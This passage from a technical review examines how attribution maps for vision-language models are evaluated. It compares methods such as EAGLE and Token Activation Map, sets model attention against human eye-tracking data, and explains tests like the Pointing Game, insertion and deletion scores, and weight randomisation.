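The example also shows a weakness of the reliance index. When EAGLE reveals the bananas, then the leaves, then the other two patches, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.85. The lowest is 0.80, so I is 0.15, although the bananas raised the probability from 0.15 to 0.80. The index leaves out that rise because it starts with one region already visible. If the lowest probability included the empty picture, I would be 2.75. The problem should be smaller with 64 regions, since one small region is less likely to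 be enough for the model to predict the word.

### Memory and time

Chen and colleagues measured the computing resources needed to make an attribution map for a word in a photograph's caption. The table gives their figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All four methods in the table can make a separate map for each word.

| Method | How it gets the scores | Observes or intervenes | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
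| Token Activation Map | Activation read-out | Observes | 18.75 GB | 4.9 s |
| LLaVA-CAM | Gradients | Observes | 44.26 GB | 24.5 s |
| iGOS++ | Mask found with gradients | Intervenes on the picture | 82.14 GB | 53.1 s |
| EAGLE | Search over regions | Intervenes on the picture | 18.03 GB | 435.6 s |

Gradient methods need more memory because the software has to store intermediate results from every layer for the backward pass. For maps of whole sentences, the gradient method iGOS++ used between about 20 and 97 GB, depending on the model and task. The Token Activation Map and EAGLE need much less because they only run the model forwards.

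EAGLE is slow because it runs the model many times. It takes 435.6 seconds per word, so making a separate map for each word of a 15-word caption would take almost two hours. Using 36 regions instead of 64 would reduce the number of evaluations from 2,080 to 666 but make the map coarser. EAGLE can also make one map for a whole sentence in about the same time as for a single word.

These measurements don't include attention maps, but those should take little extra compute, since the model already calculates the weights. Tracing indirect routes can be fast too. Yuan and colleagues report about 0.24 seconds for part of an answer and 0.26 seconds for all of it. The times are close because their method builds its matrix once and reuses it for every word. With about 3,000 tokens, it needed 31 GB of memory, compared with 87 GB for AttnLRP, which passes scores backwards through the layers.

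EAGLE alters only the picture, so a researcher could use it on a commercial system if that system reported the probability of the chosen word with the earlier words held fixed. However, each map would require thousands of queries.

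## Comparing model maps with human gaze

One way to check an attribution map is to compare it with a recording of where people looked in the same picture. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) was an early study of whether humans and deep networks look at the same regions. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) lists it among several studies from 2016 to 2021 in which models' attention matched people's poorly. In captioning, a program that only marked visually striking regions came closer to human attention than the model did.

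Models have changed a great deal since then. Newer studies test whether a map covers the regions people look at and also whether it changes with the words as people's gaze does.

### Visual world experiments on models

In a visual world experiment, the picture can stay the same while the words change. If a model's map then shifts the way people's gaze does, the picture alone cannot explain the shift.

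In 2024, a team of linguists compared LLaVA-1.5's attention with human gaze, using 28 pairs of sentences such as "Tonight, James will wear the nice tie" and "Tonight, Kate will wear the nice dress". Each pair came with a picture of four objects, here a tie, a dress, a drill and a hairdryer. The linguists gave the model progressively longer parts of each sentence and measured its attention from the latest word to each object. People who had heard the same kind of sentence in an earlier experiment looked more at the tie and the dress after "wear". They also looked more at the tie after "James" and at the dress after "Kate".

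The verb affected LLaVA's attention. Wearable things got about 1 percentage point more of the model's attention after "wear" and 4 points more after "the nice", while they got 9 points more of people's looks. The name made no difference to the model's attention at any point. But when the linguists removed the final noun and had the model fill it in, the model chose a noun that fitted the name's gender about twice as often as one that did not. The name may have influenced the choice through the text alone, or through the image in a way that did not appear in the attention weights.

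The result also depended on the cartoon-like drawings. When the linguists replaced them with pictures of real objects, the name did affect the model's attention after the verb. So the first result does not show that LLaVA's attention is unaffected by gender in general.

Shankar and colleagues repeated Altmann and Kamide's experiment, in which people look at a cake sooner after "eat" than after "move". They used 18 of the original scenes and four versions of CLIP. From the attribution scores for each unfinished sentence, they calculated:

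target preference = score of the target − average score of the other objects

Before the noun, the preference for the target was 0.267 higher after verbs like "eat" than after verbs like "move" (t = 4.60, pooled over the four models). Each model showed the effect separately, with differences from 0.227 to 0.318. At the noun, the pooled difference fell to 0.033, too small to distinguish from zero with this amount of data. People show the same pattern, because the verb no longer matters once they hear "cake."

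One baseline scores objects by how eye-catching they are. It cannot produce the effect, because the picture is the same for both verbs. Another baseline used only CLIP's text encoder to compare the unfinished sentence with the names of the objects, and it showed a weak trend in the same direction (p = 0.081). Although this trend was not significant, the text alone may still explain part of the effect, so it is unclear how much the picture contributed.

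The finding also depends on how Shankar and colleagues analyzed the data. They excluded a fifth model because it gave the target a negative score as soon as the verb began. They tried four ways of handling negative scores and adopted the one that worked best, which sets them to zero. With the raw scores, none of the four remaining models showed a reliable effect, and three of the four estimates were in the opposite direction. The two larger models did show the effect under two of the other methods, so the finding is unlikely to be entirely an artifact of the analysis.

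Shankar and colleagues caution that CLIP may show this effect only because it has learned that the word "eat" and pictures of cakes tend to occur together, without working anything out from the sentence as a whole. They note that the human data from this experiment have the same weakness. A better design would show two edible objects, only one of them strongly associated with "eat", or change the subject of the sentence and keep the verb, as in the experiment with the man, the girl and the things they might ride.

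The caveat matters even more for grounding. No word has referred to the cake by the time "eat" appears, so a high score for the cake at that point is like a person's look at the trumpet on hearing "piano". It shows that the map responds to the meaning of the words, but not that it would highlight the cake when a model names it. In one scene, the best of the four models gave the fish no noticeable score after "The chef will slice", and did not recognise it even when the sentence named it.

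### Watching film clips

Kewenig, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Attention, not scale, drives human-AI alignment in multimodal language prediction*, used film scenes instead of drawings. They cut 100 six-second clips from *The Prestige* and *The Usual Suspects*, each ending just before a chosen word. Of their 600 participants, 200 watched the clips with sound, 200 watched without sound and 200 only listened. Participants read the chosen word before each clip, then rated how relevant the clip was for predicting it. Webcams recorded the gaze of those who watched.

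The researchers compared this gaze with the attention weights of CLIP and of BLIP, a network in which text positions attend directly to image patches. They divided each clip into 15 segments of 400 ms and calculated the correlation in each. The correlation with human gaze averaged 0.27 for text-to-image attention in BLIP's best layer and reached 0.233 for CLIP's attention. The gaze of two people watching the same clip had an average correlation of 0.32.

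Kewenig and colleagues report that BLIP explained 70% of the variance between people. That figure appears to be the square of 0.27 / 0.32. The unsquared ratio is 84%, which is the figure to compare with studies that do not square their ratios. Readers need to know whether a reported share of human agreement has been squared before they compare it with another.

The match may also partly result from the procedure. Participants already knew the word, so someone who had just read "departure" could search the scene for a suitcase. Searching in this way is different from looking at a cake because the sentence suggests it will come next. The webcams located gaze to within 100 to 150 pixels, around a tenth of the video's width, and the researchers chose the smoothing of the maps to bring out the difference between human and random attention. However, BLIP's attention predicted gaze better than a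 map that favours the centre of the screen.

Kewenig and colleagues also altered the attention weights in one version of CLIP, either making them all equal or shuffling them among the patches. Normally, the more confident CLIP was about a word, the higher people rated the clip's relevance. Both changes reversed this relationship by the same amount, so the network's agreement with people's ratings depended on its learned attention. But almost any damage to the weights might have had this effect, so the experiment does not show that CLIP needed to attend where people looked.

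### The human ceiling

Christian and colleagues controlled the comparison more tightly by training their own models. They recorded the eye movements of 49 people looking at 200 photographs, each showing at least one person. In the description task, 22 people described the scene aloud. In the social task, the other 27 picked someone in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to.

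The researchers then trained four small models on captions for the same two tasks, pairing each of two image encoders with each of two text generators. One encoder was a convolutional network (CNN), which builds up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and the other was a vision transformer (ViT), which exchanges information among patches through attention. The text generator was either an LSTM, an older design that keeps a running summary, or a transformer, the design behind current vision-language models. All four models divided each photograph into 196 patches, in 14 rows of 14.

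To get one map per photograph, Christian and colleagues averaged the attention weights over every word of the caption. For the two models with a transformer, they used whichever of the 32 attention heads best matched human gaze. They compared each map with each person's gaze using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on how the two maps order the regions:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

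Here dᵢ is the difference between the ranks that the two maps give to region i, and n is the number of regions. (The formula is exact if there are no ties.)

A correlation is hard to judge by itself, because people don't look at exactly the same things either. Researchers therefore divide it by a human ceiling, which in this study is the average correlation between two people doing the same task. The ceiling was only 0.248 for descriptions and 0.272 for the social task, and the four models reached between 47% and 89% of it.

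A model can exceed this ceiling. Suppose each person's gaze combines a pattern everyone shares with individual differences that are unrelated from one person to the next. If two people's gaze maps correlate at 0.25, the shared pattern correlates with each person's map at √0.25, or 0.50. A model that reproduced the shared pattern perfectly would score 200% of the ceiling. By this rough calculation, the best model's 89% is a little under half of what a map could achieve. The percentages are still useful for ranking models, but a model that scores near 100% may still have much left to explain.

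### A map spread over 195 patches

The models that matched gaze best had almost featureless maps. Christian and colleagues measured how widely each map spread its attention using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 196

effective number of patches = 196^H

Here pᵢ is the share of attention on patch i. If a map divides all its attention equally among 18 patches, the effective number is 18. If it does so among all 196 patches, the effective number is 196 and H is 1.

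For people, H averaged 0.552 in the social task and 0.617 in the description task, equivalent to about 18 patches (196^0.552) and 26 patches (196^0.617). For the models with an LSTM, H was about 0.999, or about 195 patches. Where the values for the two tasks differ, the table gives the social task first.

| | Share of the human ceiling | Effective number of patches | Similarity between maps for the two tasks |
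|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 18 and 26 | 0.66 |
| CNN with LSTM | 89% and 89% | about 195 | 0.75 |
| ViT with LSTM | 81% and 83% | about 195 | 0.77 |
| CNN with transformer | 74% and 60% | 91 to 118 | 0.34 |
| ViT with transformer | 57% and 47% | 121 to 148 | 0.35 |

A nearly even map can score higher because a rank correlation doesn't measure how large the differences are. Suppose a person looks at the photograph of the cat on the banana tree, and a researcher compares the person's gaze with two invented maps.

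| Region | Person's gaze | Diffuse map | Sharp map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 70% | 25.3% | 70% |
| Cat | 20% | 25.1% | 5% |
| Leaves | 8% | 24.9% | 10% |
| Sky | 2% | 24.7% | 15% |
| Rank correlation with gaze | – | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Overlap with gaze | – | 55% | 85% |

The diffuse map ranks the regions correctly, so its rank correlation is perfect, but it gives the sky almost as much attention as the bananas. The sharp map gives the bananas exactly the right share but ranks the cat and the sky in the wrong order. The last row shows histogram intersection, which is the sum of the smaller of the two percentages for each region. The sharp map scores much higher on this measure.

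Christian and colleagues did not rely on rank correlation alone. They repeated the comparison with histogram intersection and four other measures:

- Pearson's correlation, which compares the values in the maps instead of the ranks.
- Normalised scanpath saliency, which rescales the map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages it over the places people looked at most.
- AUC-Judd, the probability that the map scores a much-viewed pixel above another pixel in the same picture, so that 0.5 is chance.
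- Shuffled AUC, which takes the other pixel from places that people looked at in any of the pictures, and so gives less credit for favouring the centre.

Each LSTM model beat the transformer with the same encoder on all five measures in both tasks.

This is less independent support than it seems, because the four measures in the list, like rank correlation, are unaffected by how faint a map's pattern is. Blending a map with a perfectly even one makes the pattern much fainter but doesn't change any of the four scores. Only histogram intersection penalises faintness, and the LSTM models scored higher on that too, by a small margin in one of the four comparisons. They could do so because an even map overlaps somewhat with any human map, whereas a sharper map in the wrong place may overlap with it less. So the success of the diffuse maps is not just a result of using ranks. They did order the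 regions better than the transformers' maps, but the differences in attention behind that order were tiny.

Christian and colleagues suggest another reason. People have to explore a new photograph to find out what is worth describing, while a model takes in all 196 patches at once. A diffuse map covers more of the places people looked at only while exploring. Consistent with this, blurring the maps improved all four models' scores, by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points of the ceiling.

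The last column of the first table gives another reason for caution. People looked at different things in the two tasks, and the transformers' attention changed even more than people's gaze did. The LSTM models matched gaze best, but their maps changed least between tasks. The transformers also had more layers and parameters than the LSTMs, so differences between them may not be due to design alone.

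### Predicting gaze without seeing the picture

People tend to look at the centre of a photograph, partly because photographers put interesting things there. Christian and colleagues measured how strong this tendency is by predicting the gaze on each picture from the average gaze on the other 199, using nothing from the picture itself. In the description task, this prediction reached 94% of the human ceiling, more than any of the four trained models.

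The result is similar to what happens on benchmarks where models score well without the images. To correct for the habit, Christian and colleagues calculated partial correlations, which measure how well a map matches gaze after removing what the average gaze on other pictures can explain. They adjusted the ceiling in the same way.

| Source of the map | Description task | After removing centre bias | Social task | After removing centre bias |
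|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person (the ceiling) | 0.248 | 0.203 | 0.272 | 0.237 |
| CNN with LSTM | 0.222 | 0.109 | 0.241 | 0.161 |
| ViT with LSTM | 0.206 | 0.128 | 0.221 | 0.157 |
| CNN with transformer | 0.152 | 0.098 | 0.201 | 0.128 |
| ViT with transformer | 0.118 | 0.072 | 0.155 | 0.122 |
| Average gaze on other pictures | 0.233 | −0.005 | 0.203 | −0.005 |
| Outlines of the people in the picture | 0.200 | 0.147 | 0.266 | 0.218 |
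| Spectral residual | 0.191 | 0.146 | 0.186 | 0.144 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 0.234 | 0.180 | 0.234 | 0.185 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.163 | 0.065 | 0.207 | 0.129 |

Removing centre bias lowers the four models to between 36% and 68% of the new ceiling. They still predict something about the individual picture. In the description task, the ViT with an LSTM overtakes the CNN with an LSTM. But simpler maps do as well or better. Spectral residual is a formula that marks the parts of an image with unusual visual statistics and uses no language. It beats all four trained models in the description task once centre bias is removed. In the social task, the outlines of the people in the picture do much better than any of the trained models.

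Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B are open vision-language models that other groups trained on far more data. Molmo kept most of its match with human gaze after the correction, but Qwen did not. Qwen's low score is not evidence that its words depend less on the image, because the figures come from a single attention head in each model, which Christian and colleagues chose for its similarity to human gaze rather than its influence on the words.

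Which model seems most human also depends on the human data used for comparison. When Christian and colleagues used the same attention maps to predict the brain activity of eight people looking at photographs, the choice of encoder mattered, but using an LSTM or a transformer made no overall difference. The participants kept their eyes on the centre of the picture, which may partly explain why these results differ from the gaze results.

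### Asking a model where people look

The word "attention" sometimes refers instead to a model's predictions of where people would look. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) prompted GPT-4o to make such predictions for 33 pictures of streets, corridors and other everyday places. The model replied with 20 to 25 weighted points per picture, which the researchers blurred into a heat map and compared with the gaze of ten students. The average AUC-Judd was 0.81. Gemini Pro did slightly better, at 0.84.

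These maps show what a model can predict about people, but not which parts of the picture it uses to produce other words. The prompt also told the model to favour faces, people, vehicles and hazards, and to apply a mild centre bias. Since a centre bias alone can match gaze well, comparing the result with chance reveals little about how well the model analysed the individual scenes. A better baseline would be the students' average gaze on the other 32 pictures.

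### Is likeness to gaze evidence of grounding?

The argument for comparing model maps with human gaze is that speakers usually look at a thing shortly before naming it. Where a speaker looks just before saying "bananas" is therefore a likely evidence region for the word, identified without a researcher having to choose it in advance. Gaze can also pick out helpful context that an outline of the bananas would leave out. If a model's map for a word agrees with this independent record, that agreement deserves some weight.

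That argument needs a map and a gaze recording for the same word. A comparison that averages over a whole caption discards this information, and so does one that pools all of a person's looks at a picture. A researcher who had both could calculate:

word-specific match = r(map for "bananas", gaze before "bananas") − r(map for "bananas", gaze before "cat")

Suppose the two correlations are 0.24 and 0.22, with a human ceiling of 0.25. The word-specific match is then only 0.02, even though the first correlation is close to the ceiling. Nearly all of the agreement comes from things unrelated to the word, such as a shared tendency to favour the centre of the picture. The experiments with "wear" and "eat" are more persuasive than the overall scores because they compare different words for the same picture.

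The argument against this evidence is that even a perfect word-specific match with human gaze would not settle whether the model's words are grounded in what it sees. Speakers in Griffin's study looked at the axe even when they were about to call it a hammer, and a gaze-like map would fit equally well whether the model said "green" or "yellow".

A poor match between a model's map and human gaze is not good evidence against grounding either. If information from the image reached the word through the question's token positions, a map of attention from the last position may look nothing like human gaze, even though the word depends entirely on the bananas.

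The objections seem to rule out treating a map's overall similarity to human gaze as evidence that a word is grounded. Similarity in how the maps and gaze change from word to word is more useful. It is relevant to specificity, but only if other evidence shows that the maps track what the model used.

### Training a model to look where people look

If people look at the regions that matter, training a model to attend to those regions might improve its words. Pani and Yang (2025), in *Gaze-VLM*, tried this with video from head-mounted cameras that also recorded the wearer's gaze. They added an attention block between the image encoder and the language part of the model, and a penalty during training for attention that differs from gaze:

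training loss = text loss + λ · Σ_t Σᵢ A_ti · log(A_ti / G_ti)

A_ti is the share of the block's attention that goes to patch i in frame t, and G_ti is the share of human gaze on the same patch. The penalty is zero when the two distributions are identical, and λ sets its weight. After training, the model needs only the video.

Pani and Yang trained five open models to describe what the wearer was doing or would do in the next two seconds. They scored each description by how close its meaning was to a reference written by GPT-4V. For predictions, OpenFlamingo's score rose from 0.653 to 0.751, and the other four models improved by similar amounts. Adding attention layers without the gaze penalty raised OpenFlamingo's score only to 0.670, so the extra layers explain little of the gain.

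After the training, the share of the model's ten most attended patches that fell within the human gaze map also rose, from 42% to 68%. In a blind check of 200 examples, the number of descriptions with clearly invented content fell from 41 to 28. This reduction is encouraging but uncertain, because its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 14 percentage points if the two sets of descriptions are treated as independent samples.

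It is also unclear how much the gain depends on exactly where people looked. OpenFlamingo scored 0.651 when trained on a single gaze point per frame, no better than without gaze. It improved only when Pani and Yang combined the gaze points from 200 ms of video. A useful control would be to train the model on gaze from unrelated frames, or on a map that only favours the centre. If either helped as much, the benefit would come from concentrating attention on a plausible area rather than from where people looked in each frame.

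Whatever the cause of the improvement, this training makes likeness to gaze much less useful as a test. A match with gaze needs explaining when the model was not trained to produce one, but after this training the penalty explains it. CodeV was rewarded in training for enlarging the right region, yet it usually answered that it did not see the target there. Similarly, a model can learn to direct the attention block at the bananas while its later layers still take the colour from the language prior.

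The block produces one map per frame, not one per word, so comparing the map with human gaze cannot separate the grounding of "green" from that of "cat". Repainting the bananas is still a fair test of such a model, because the gaze penalty does not reward it for changing "green" to "yellow" when the colour changes.

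## Testing attribution maps for timing, specificity and counterfactual dependence

An attribution map is a hypothesis about which parts of a picture led a model to produce a word. If a model calls some bananas "green" and the map for that word is bright over the bananas, the map could still be wrong in three ways. That region may have mattered for an earlier word but not for "green" (timing), it may be bright for every word in the caption (specificity), or hiding it may not affect the model's use of "green" (counterfactual dependence). Each fault has a separate test, and a map can pass one test and fail another.

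### Patterns inherited from earlier words

When a model writes "unripe green bananas", the position that outputs "green" already contains information from "unripe", so a map for "green" can highlight whatever mattered for "unripe". Liang and colleagues describe this kind of overlap between a word's map and the maps of earlier words and punctuation marks.

Like Li and colleagues, Liang and colleagues subtract a weighted average of the earlier maps, but they weight the maps in the opposite way, giving the most weight to the least related words, because the map of a related word may show evidence that belongs to both words. The two groups cannot both be right about where the interference comes from.

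Liang and colleagues' maps score 44.5 with Qwen2-VL-2B on captions of everyday photographs, and Li and colleagues' score 39.1. But Liang and colleagues' method also averages maps from several versions of the picture, so the weights may not be the reason for the higher score. The score also rewards maps that match the outlines of objects, and a map can match them without showing what the model used.

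These particular maps probably don't inherit anything from earlier words. Both methods compute the map from the vectors at the image tokens, which in the usual design cannot attend to the caption, so an earlier word cannot have changed them. If the maps for "fork" and "plate" overlap, it is more likely because the model's output weights for the two words are similar. Attention and gradient maps can inherit patterns from earlier words because they start from the position that outputs the word being mapped. A researcher can test for this by replacing "unripe" with "large" in the caption and making the map for "green" again.

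Earlier words may also carry real information about later ones. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, found that maps for "a" already highlight the object that the next word names, such as the horse in "leads a horse". Their method uses only the attention heads that matter most for the chosen word. Blocking each head in turn for every word would take too long, so they estimate the effect of blocking a head's attention to a set of patches:

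estimated drop in the word's score = Σⱼ Aⱼ(Gⱼ − Ḡ) / (1 − Σⱼ Aⱼ)

Both sums run over the blocked patches. Aⱼ is the attention weight on patch j, Gⱼ is the gradient for that weight, and Ḡ is the head's average gradient, weighted by attention. The denominator accounts for the increase in the other weights when patches are blocked. For "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5 caption, the method kept 71 of 1,024 heads. In actual knockouts on six models, heads chosen this way affected the word more than heads chosen by five other criteria.

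Wahba and colleagues test whether the map for "a" is specific to the horse. They hide the patches that the map ranks highest and measure how far the log probability of "horse" falls. They then subtract the average fall from doing the same with the maps of other function words in the caption, so a map that is the same for every word scores zero. The test links the map for "a" to the word "horse", but it does not show that the model needed the horse to write "a". It might have, since English requires "an" before some nouns.

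If such maps are right, subtracting the map for "a" from the map for "horse" could remove the highlighting on the horse. The finding also counts against part of Li and colleagues' scoring, which penalises a function word's map for highlighting any part of the picture.

### Image content absorbed before the answer

A map can also start too late in the computation. Knockout experiments by Osaka and colleagues showed that a model can answer a counting question without attending to the image from the answer's position. A map of attention from that position would therefore show weights the model did not need.

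What an attention map shows also depends on the layer it comes from. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, found that LLaVA-1.5's attention to the image narrowed sharply at layer 2 and then changed little for about 28 layers. The vectors at the image tokens also changed little through the middle layers. Mann and colleagues conclude that a late attention map is a "stale record" of what the model took in many layers earlier. PaliGemma, another open model, did not show this pattern.

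Reasoning models can take in the image while they write their reasoning and then answer from that text. To trace this indirect path, Gong and colleagues multiply two tables of attention weights, one linking the image to the reasoning and one linking the reasoning to the answer. Their map uses the product instead of the answer's direct attention to the image. The result is only a rough guide because both tables come from the same layer. In the model, what a reasoning token gathers in one layer becomes available to the answer only in the next.

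Methods that hide part of the picture and rerun the model avoid most of these problems, because the hidden content cannot reach the word by any route. But researchers usually keep the earlier words of the caption fixed, so the model can still predict "green" from an earlier word such as "unripe". The map for "green" can then be dim even though the colour originally came from the picture.

### The Pointing Game

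The Pointing Game, a common test of specificity, takes the highest point on a word's map and counts a hit if that point lies inside the box or outline that people drew around the named object. The table gives the hit rates Chen and colleagues found with boxes, using captions of everyday photographs.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 24.7% | 21.8% |
| Token Activation Map | 18.2% | 53.7% |
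| iGOS++ | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| EAGLE | 80.5% | 77.9% |

Li and colleagues' Token Activation Map does far better on one model than on the other. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the method's reliance on the model's internal activations.

Hit rates are hard to interpret without a baseline. If a box fills 40% of a photograph, a random point hits it 40% of the time, and a point in the centre probably does better. A map that always highlights the largest object would also score well on captions that name that object. To test specificity, researchers could score the map for "cat" against the box around the bananas and subtract that from its score against the box around the cat.

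In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used controls of this kind on chest X-rays. They measured how well the most attended tenth of the patches in MedGemma-4B, an open medical model, covered the box a radiologist had drawn. Coverage was slightly lower for the true box (0.037) than for boxes they had shifted, moved far away or resized (0.042 to 0.052).

Their second test, on 643 cases with outlined findings, gave a less one-sided result. They included conventional X-ray classifiers to show that a map can pass, and concluded that the classifiers pass and the vision-language models fail. But when they multiplied MedGemma's attention by its gradient, the map's peak fell inside the outline in 44% to 51% of cases, compared with 37.5% for Grad-CAM on one of the classifiers. No vision-language map put more than 22% of its heat inside the outline, but that classifier's maps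 put only 20.9% there. By these measures, the vision-language maps were about as good as the classifier's.

### Patches that attract attention whatever the word

On the same 643 cases, the peak of Qwen3-VL-8B's attention never fell inside the outline, though even a random point occasionally would. This may be because the peak sat on an attention sink, a token that attracts attention regardless of what the text is about.

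*AnswerMap* (2026) presents evidence of sinks in the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. The model received a phrase such as "a truck number 14 on a snow bank" and pointed to the object by writing its coordinates. The researchers calculated how often a map for the phrase scored that place above a random one, where 0.5 is chance. The attention map from the best of the model's 36 layers scored only 0.380, while the Token Activation Map scored 0.693. The centre of the attention map hardly moved from one phrase to the next. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the best layer scored 0.634, so attention can be informative in some models.

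Subtracting the map for "cat" from the map for "green", as the specificity formula does, cancels out sinks. Wahba and colleagues avoid sinks by building their maps from gradients instead of attention weights.

Maps can also fail to follow the words for other reasons. *CREG* (2026) examined maps for questions about how objects lie relative to one another. It measured the direction from the reference object to the map's heat, then repeated the measurement from random points in the picture. The reference object gave no better a reading than the random points. Most of the variation came from differences between pictures, and little came from the relation in the question.

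### Maps from a model with random weights

An attribution map that traces the edges in a picture can look convincing even if it is unrelated to the model's decision. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) credits this warning to Adebayo and colleagues, who proposed two checks in 2018. The first replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, usually starting with the layers nearest the output. The second retrains the model on shuffled labels. In both cases the map should change a great deal, because what the model learned has changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes passing these checks as necessary but not sufficient for a method to be informative.

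Recent repeats of this test on image classifiers show that some popular methods still produce similar maps after part of the model is randomised. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a crop disease classifier on 40 images. When the researchers randomised the final layer, the correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps was 0.39, and it fell below 0.2 as they randomised more layers. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, the correlation was still 0.81 after they had randomised both the final layer and the last block of features.

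The result of a weight-randomisation test depends on how researchers compare the maps. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a medical image classifier, randomising the weights changed the ranking of patches in one kind of map so much that the brightest tenth overlapped with the original's by only 10.9%, when chance is 10%. Yet the two maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own would suggest that the map doesn't depend on the weights. Smooth maps without negative values have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of what they show. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out another common similarity measure, citing 2023 work which found that scores can stay deceptively high after randomisation.

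No published work appears to have repeated either check on a vision-language model's attribution maps. The closest is a control in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which put random weights into the language part of four such models. Their accuracy fell to between 12% and 24%, where guessing would give 20%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an internal measure of alignment, calculated with noise as the image, fell only from 0.745 to 0.669. The paper attributes the high values to training, but this model kept most of its value with random weights. Attribution maps need the same control, which requires no extra training.

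### Insertion and deletion

Most tests of counterfactual dependence hide the regions that a map ranks highest and see what happens to the word. Two scores summarise the result. Insertion starts with everything hidden and reveals the regions in the map's order. Deletion starts with the whole picture and hides them in the same order. For a picture with N regions:

insertion = average over r = 0 … N of p(word | only the top r regions visible)

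deletion = average over r = 0 … N of p(word | the top r regions hidden)

A good map has a high insertion score, because a few regions are enough to make the word probable, and a low deletion score, because hiding those regions makes the word improbable.

A random ranking has the same expected insertion and deletion scores. The first r regions revealed by the insertion test are a random set, and so are the r regions left after the deletion test has hidden N − r. The expected probability with r regions visible is therefore the same in both tests, and so is its average over r. This holds for any model and picture, provided that both tests hide regions in the same way. Reversing a ranking swaps its two scores.

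In the earlier example with four patches, for instance, the probability of "green" was 0.15 with the bananas and leaves both hidden, 0.45 with only the leaves visible, 0.80 with only the bananas visible and 0.85 with both visible.

| Order of the patches | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE: bananas, leaves, cat, sky | 0.70 | 0.35 | +0.35 |
| Attention weight: sky, leaves, bananas, cat | 0.49 | 0.56 | −0.07 |
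| Average over all 24 orders | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

An insertion score of 0.54 is no better than chance here, because a random order also achieves it. The difference between the insertion and deletion scores is easier to interpret, because its expected value for a random ranking is always zero.

Chen and colleagues report that LLaVA-CAM had an insertion score of 0.530 and a deletion score of 0.532 for whole captions by LLaVA-1.5. The difference is −0.002, so its ranking did no better than expected from a random one. EAGLE scored 0.597 for insertion and 0.455 for deletion, a difference of 0.142. The next table gives the differences for these captions and for single words.

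| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, whole captions | LLaVA-1.5-7B, single words | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | −0.002 | +0.003 | −0.060 |
| Token Activation Map | – | −0.030 | +0.260 |
| iGOS++ | +0.013 | +0.028 | +0.134 |
| EAGLE | +0.142 | +0.435 | +0.598 |

On LLaVA-1.5, iGOS++ found the named object in 66% of cases, but its ranking of the regions was only slightly better than random. The Pointing Game uses only a map's peak, while insertion and deletion use the full ranking, so a good score on the Pointing Game does not guarantee good insertion and deletion scores.

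Gong and colleagues report deletion and insertion results only after changing 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels. The symmetry between deletion and insertion does not help here, because hiding a random 5% of a picture leaves far more of it visible than revealing a random 5% does. Their maps did better on deletion than those from other methods, but they report no comparison with a random ranking, so the size of the advantage over chance is unclear.

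### When the score resembles the goal

EAGLE's lead is partly built in. The method looks for an order of regions that maximises the sum of its objective F over every step. Because F combines the same two probabilities that insertion and deletion average, the sum works out, apart from the end points, as

Σᵣ F(top r regions) ≈ N · (insertion − deletion + 1)

EAGLE searches for the order with the largest difference between insertion and deletion, and Chen and colleagues then score it on the same two measures.

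The paper's experiment on the two halves of F shows the effect. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B and whole captions, searching only for sufficient regions gave an insertion score of 0.698 and a deletion score of 0.525. Searching only for necessary regions gave an insertion score of 0.618 and a deletion score of 0.461, and using both halves gave 0.701 and 0.460. The sufficiency half mainly improved the insertion score, and the necessity half mainly improved the deletion score.

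The effects are still real, because the word did become less probable when those regions were hidden. But the comparison is unfair to methods that weren't optimised for the test. A search that tries thousands of partly hidden pictures may also find combinations that raise the probability for reasons that don't apply to the intact photograph. EAGLE's results on the Pointing Game are more independent evidence in its favour, since the search doesn't use the boxes.

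### Hiding the brightest region

*AnswerMap* uses a simpler test with a random control. The researchers turned the brightest eighth of the picture grey and repeated questions that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly. TextVQA questions are about writing in photographs, and GQA questions are about objects and their relations.

| Region hidden according to | Answers that changed, TextVQA | Answers that changed, GQA |
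|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion (hiding one cell at a time) | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Attention and gradients passed back through the layers | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Token Activation Map | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random choice | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The attention map did better than chance on TextVQA but missed much of what mattered. It did no better than chance on GQA.

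The AnswerMap method shows the model one strip of the picture at a time, eight rows and then eight columns, and asks whether the strip contains what the question is about. It multiplies the probabilities of "yes":

map(row i, column j) = p(yes | row i) · p(yes | column j)

This method takes 16 queries and no access to the model's internals, so the researchers could also run it on a commercial model, GPT-6-sol. The map shows where the model recognises something in isolation, which may not be where its answer came from. Only the deletion test checks whether the answer depends on that region. If a picture contains two matching objects, the map also highlights the two empty places where one object's row crosses the other's column.

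Deletion, like the evidence-region test, removes the bananas along with their colour. A researcher would therefore have to repaint the map's brightest region, instead of hiding it, to test the word "green" itself.

### Is attention an explanation?

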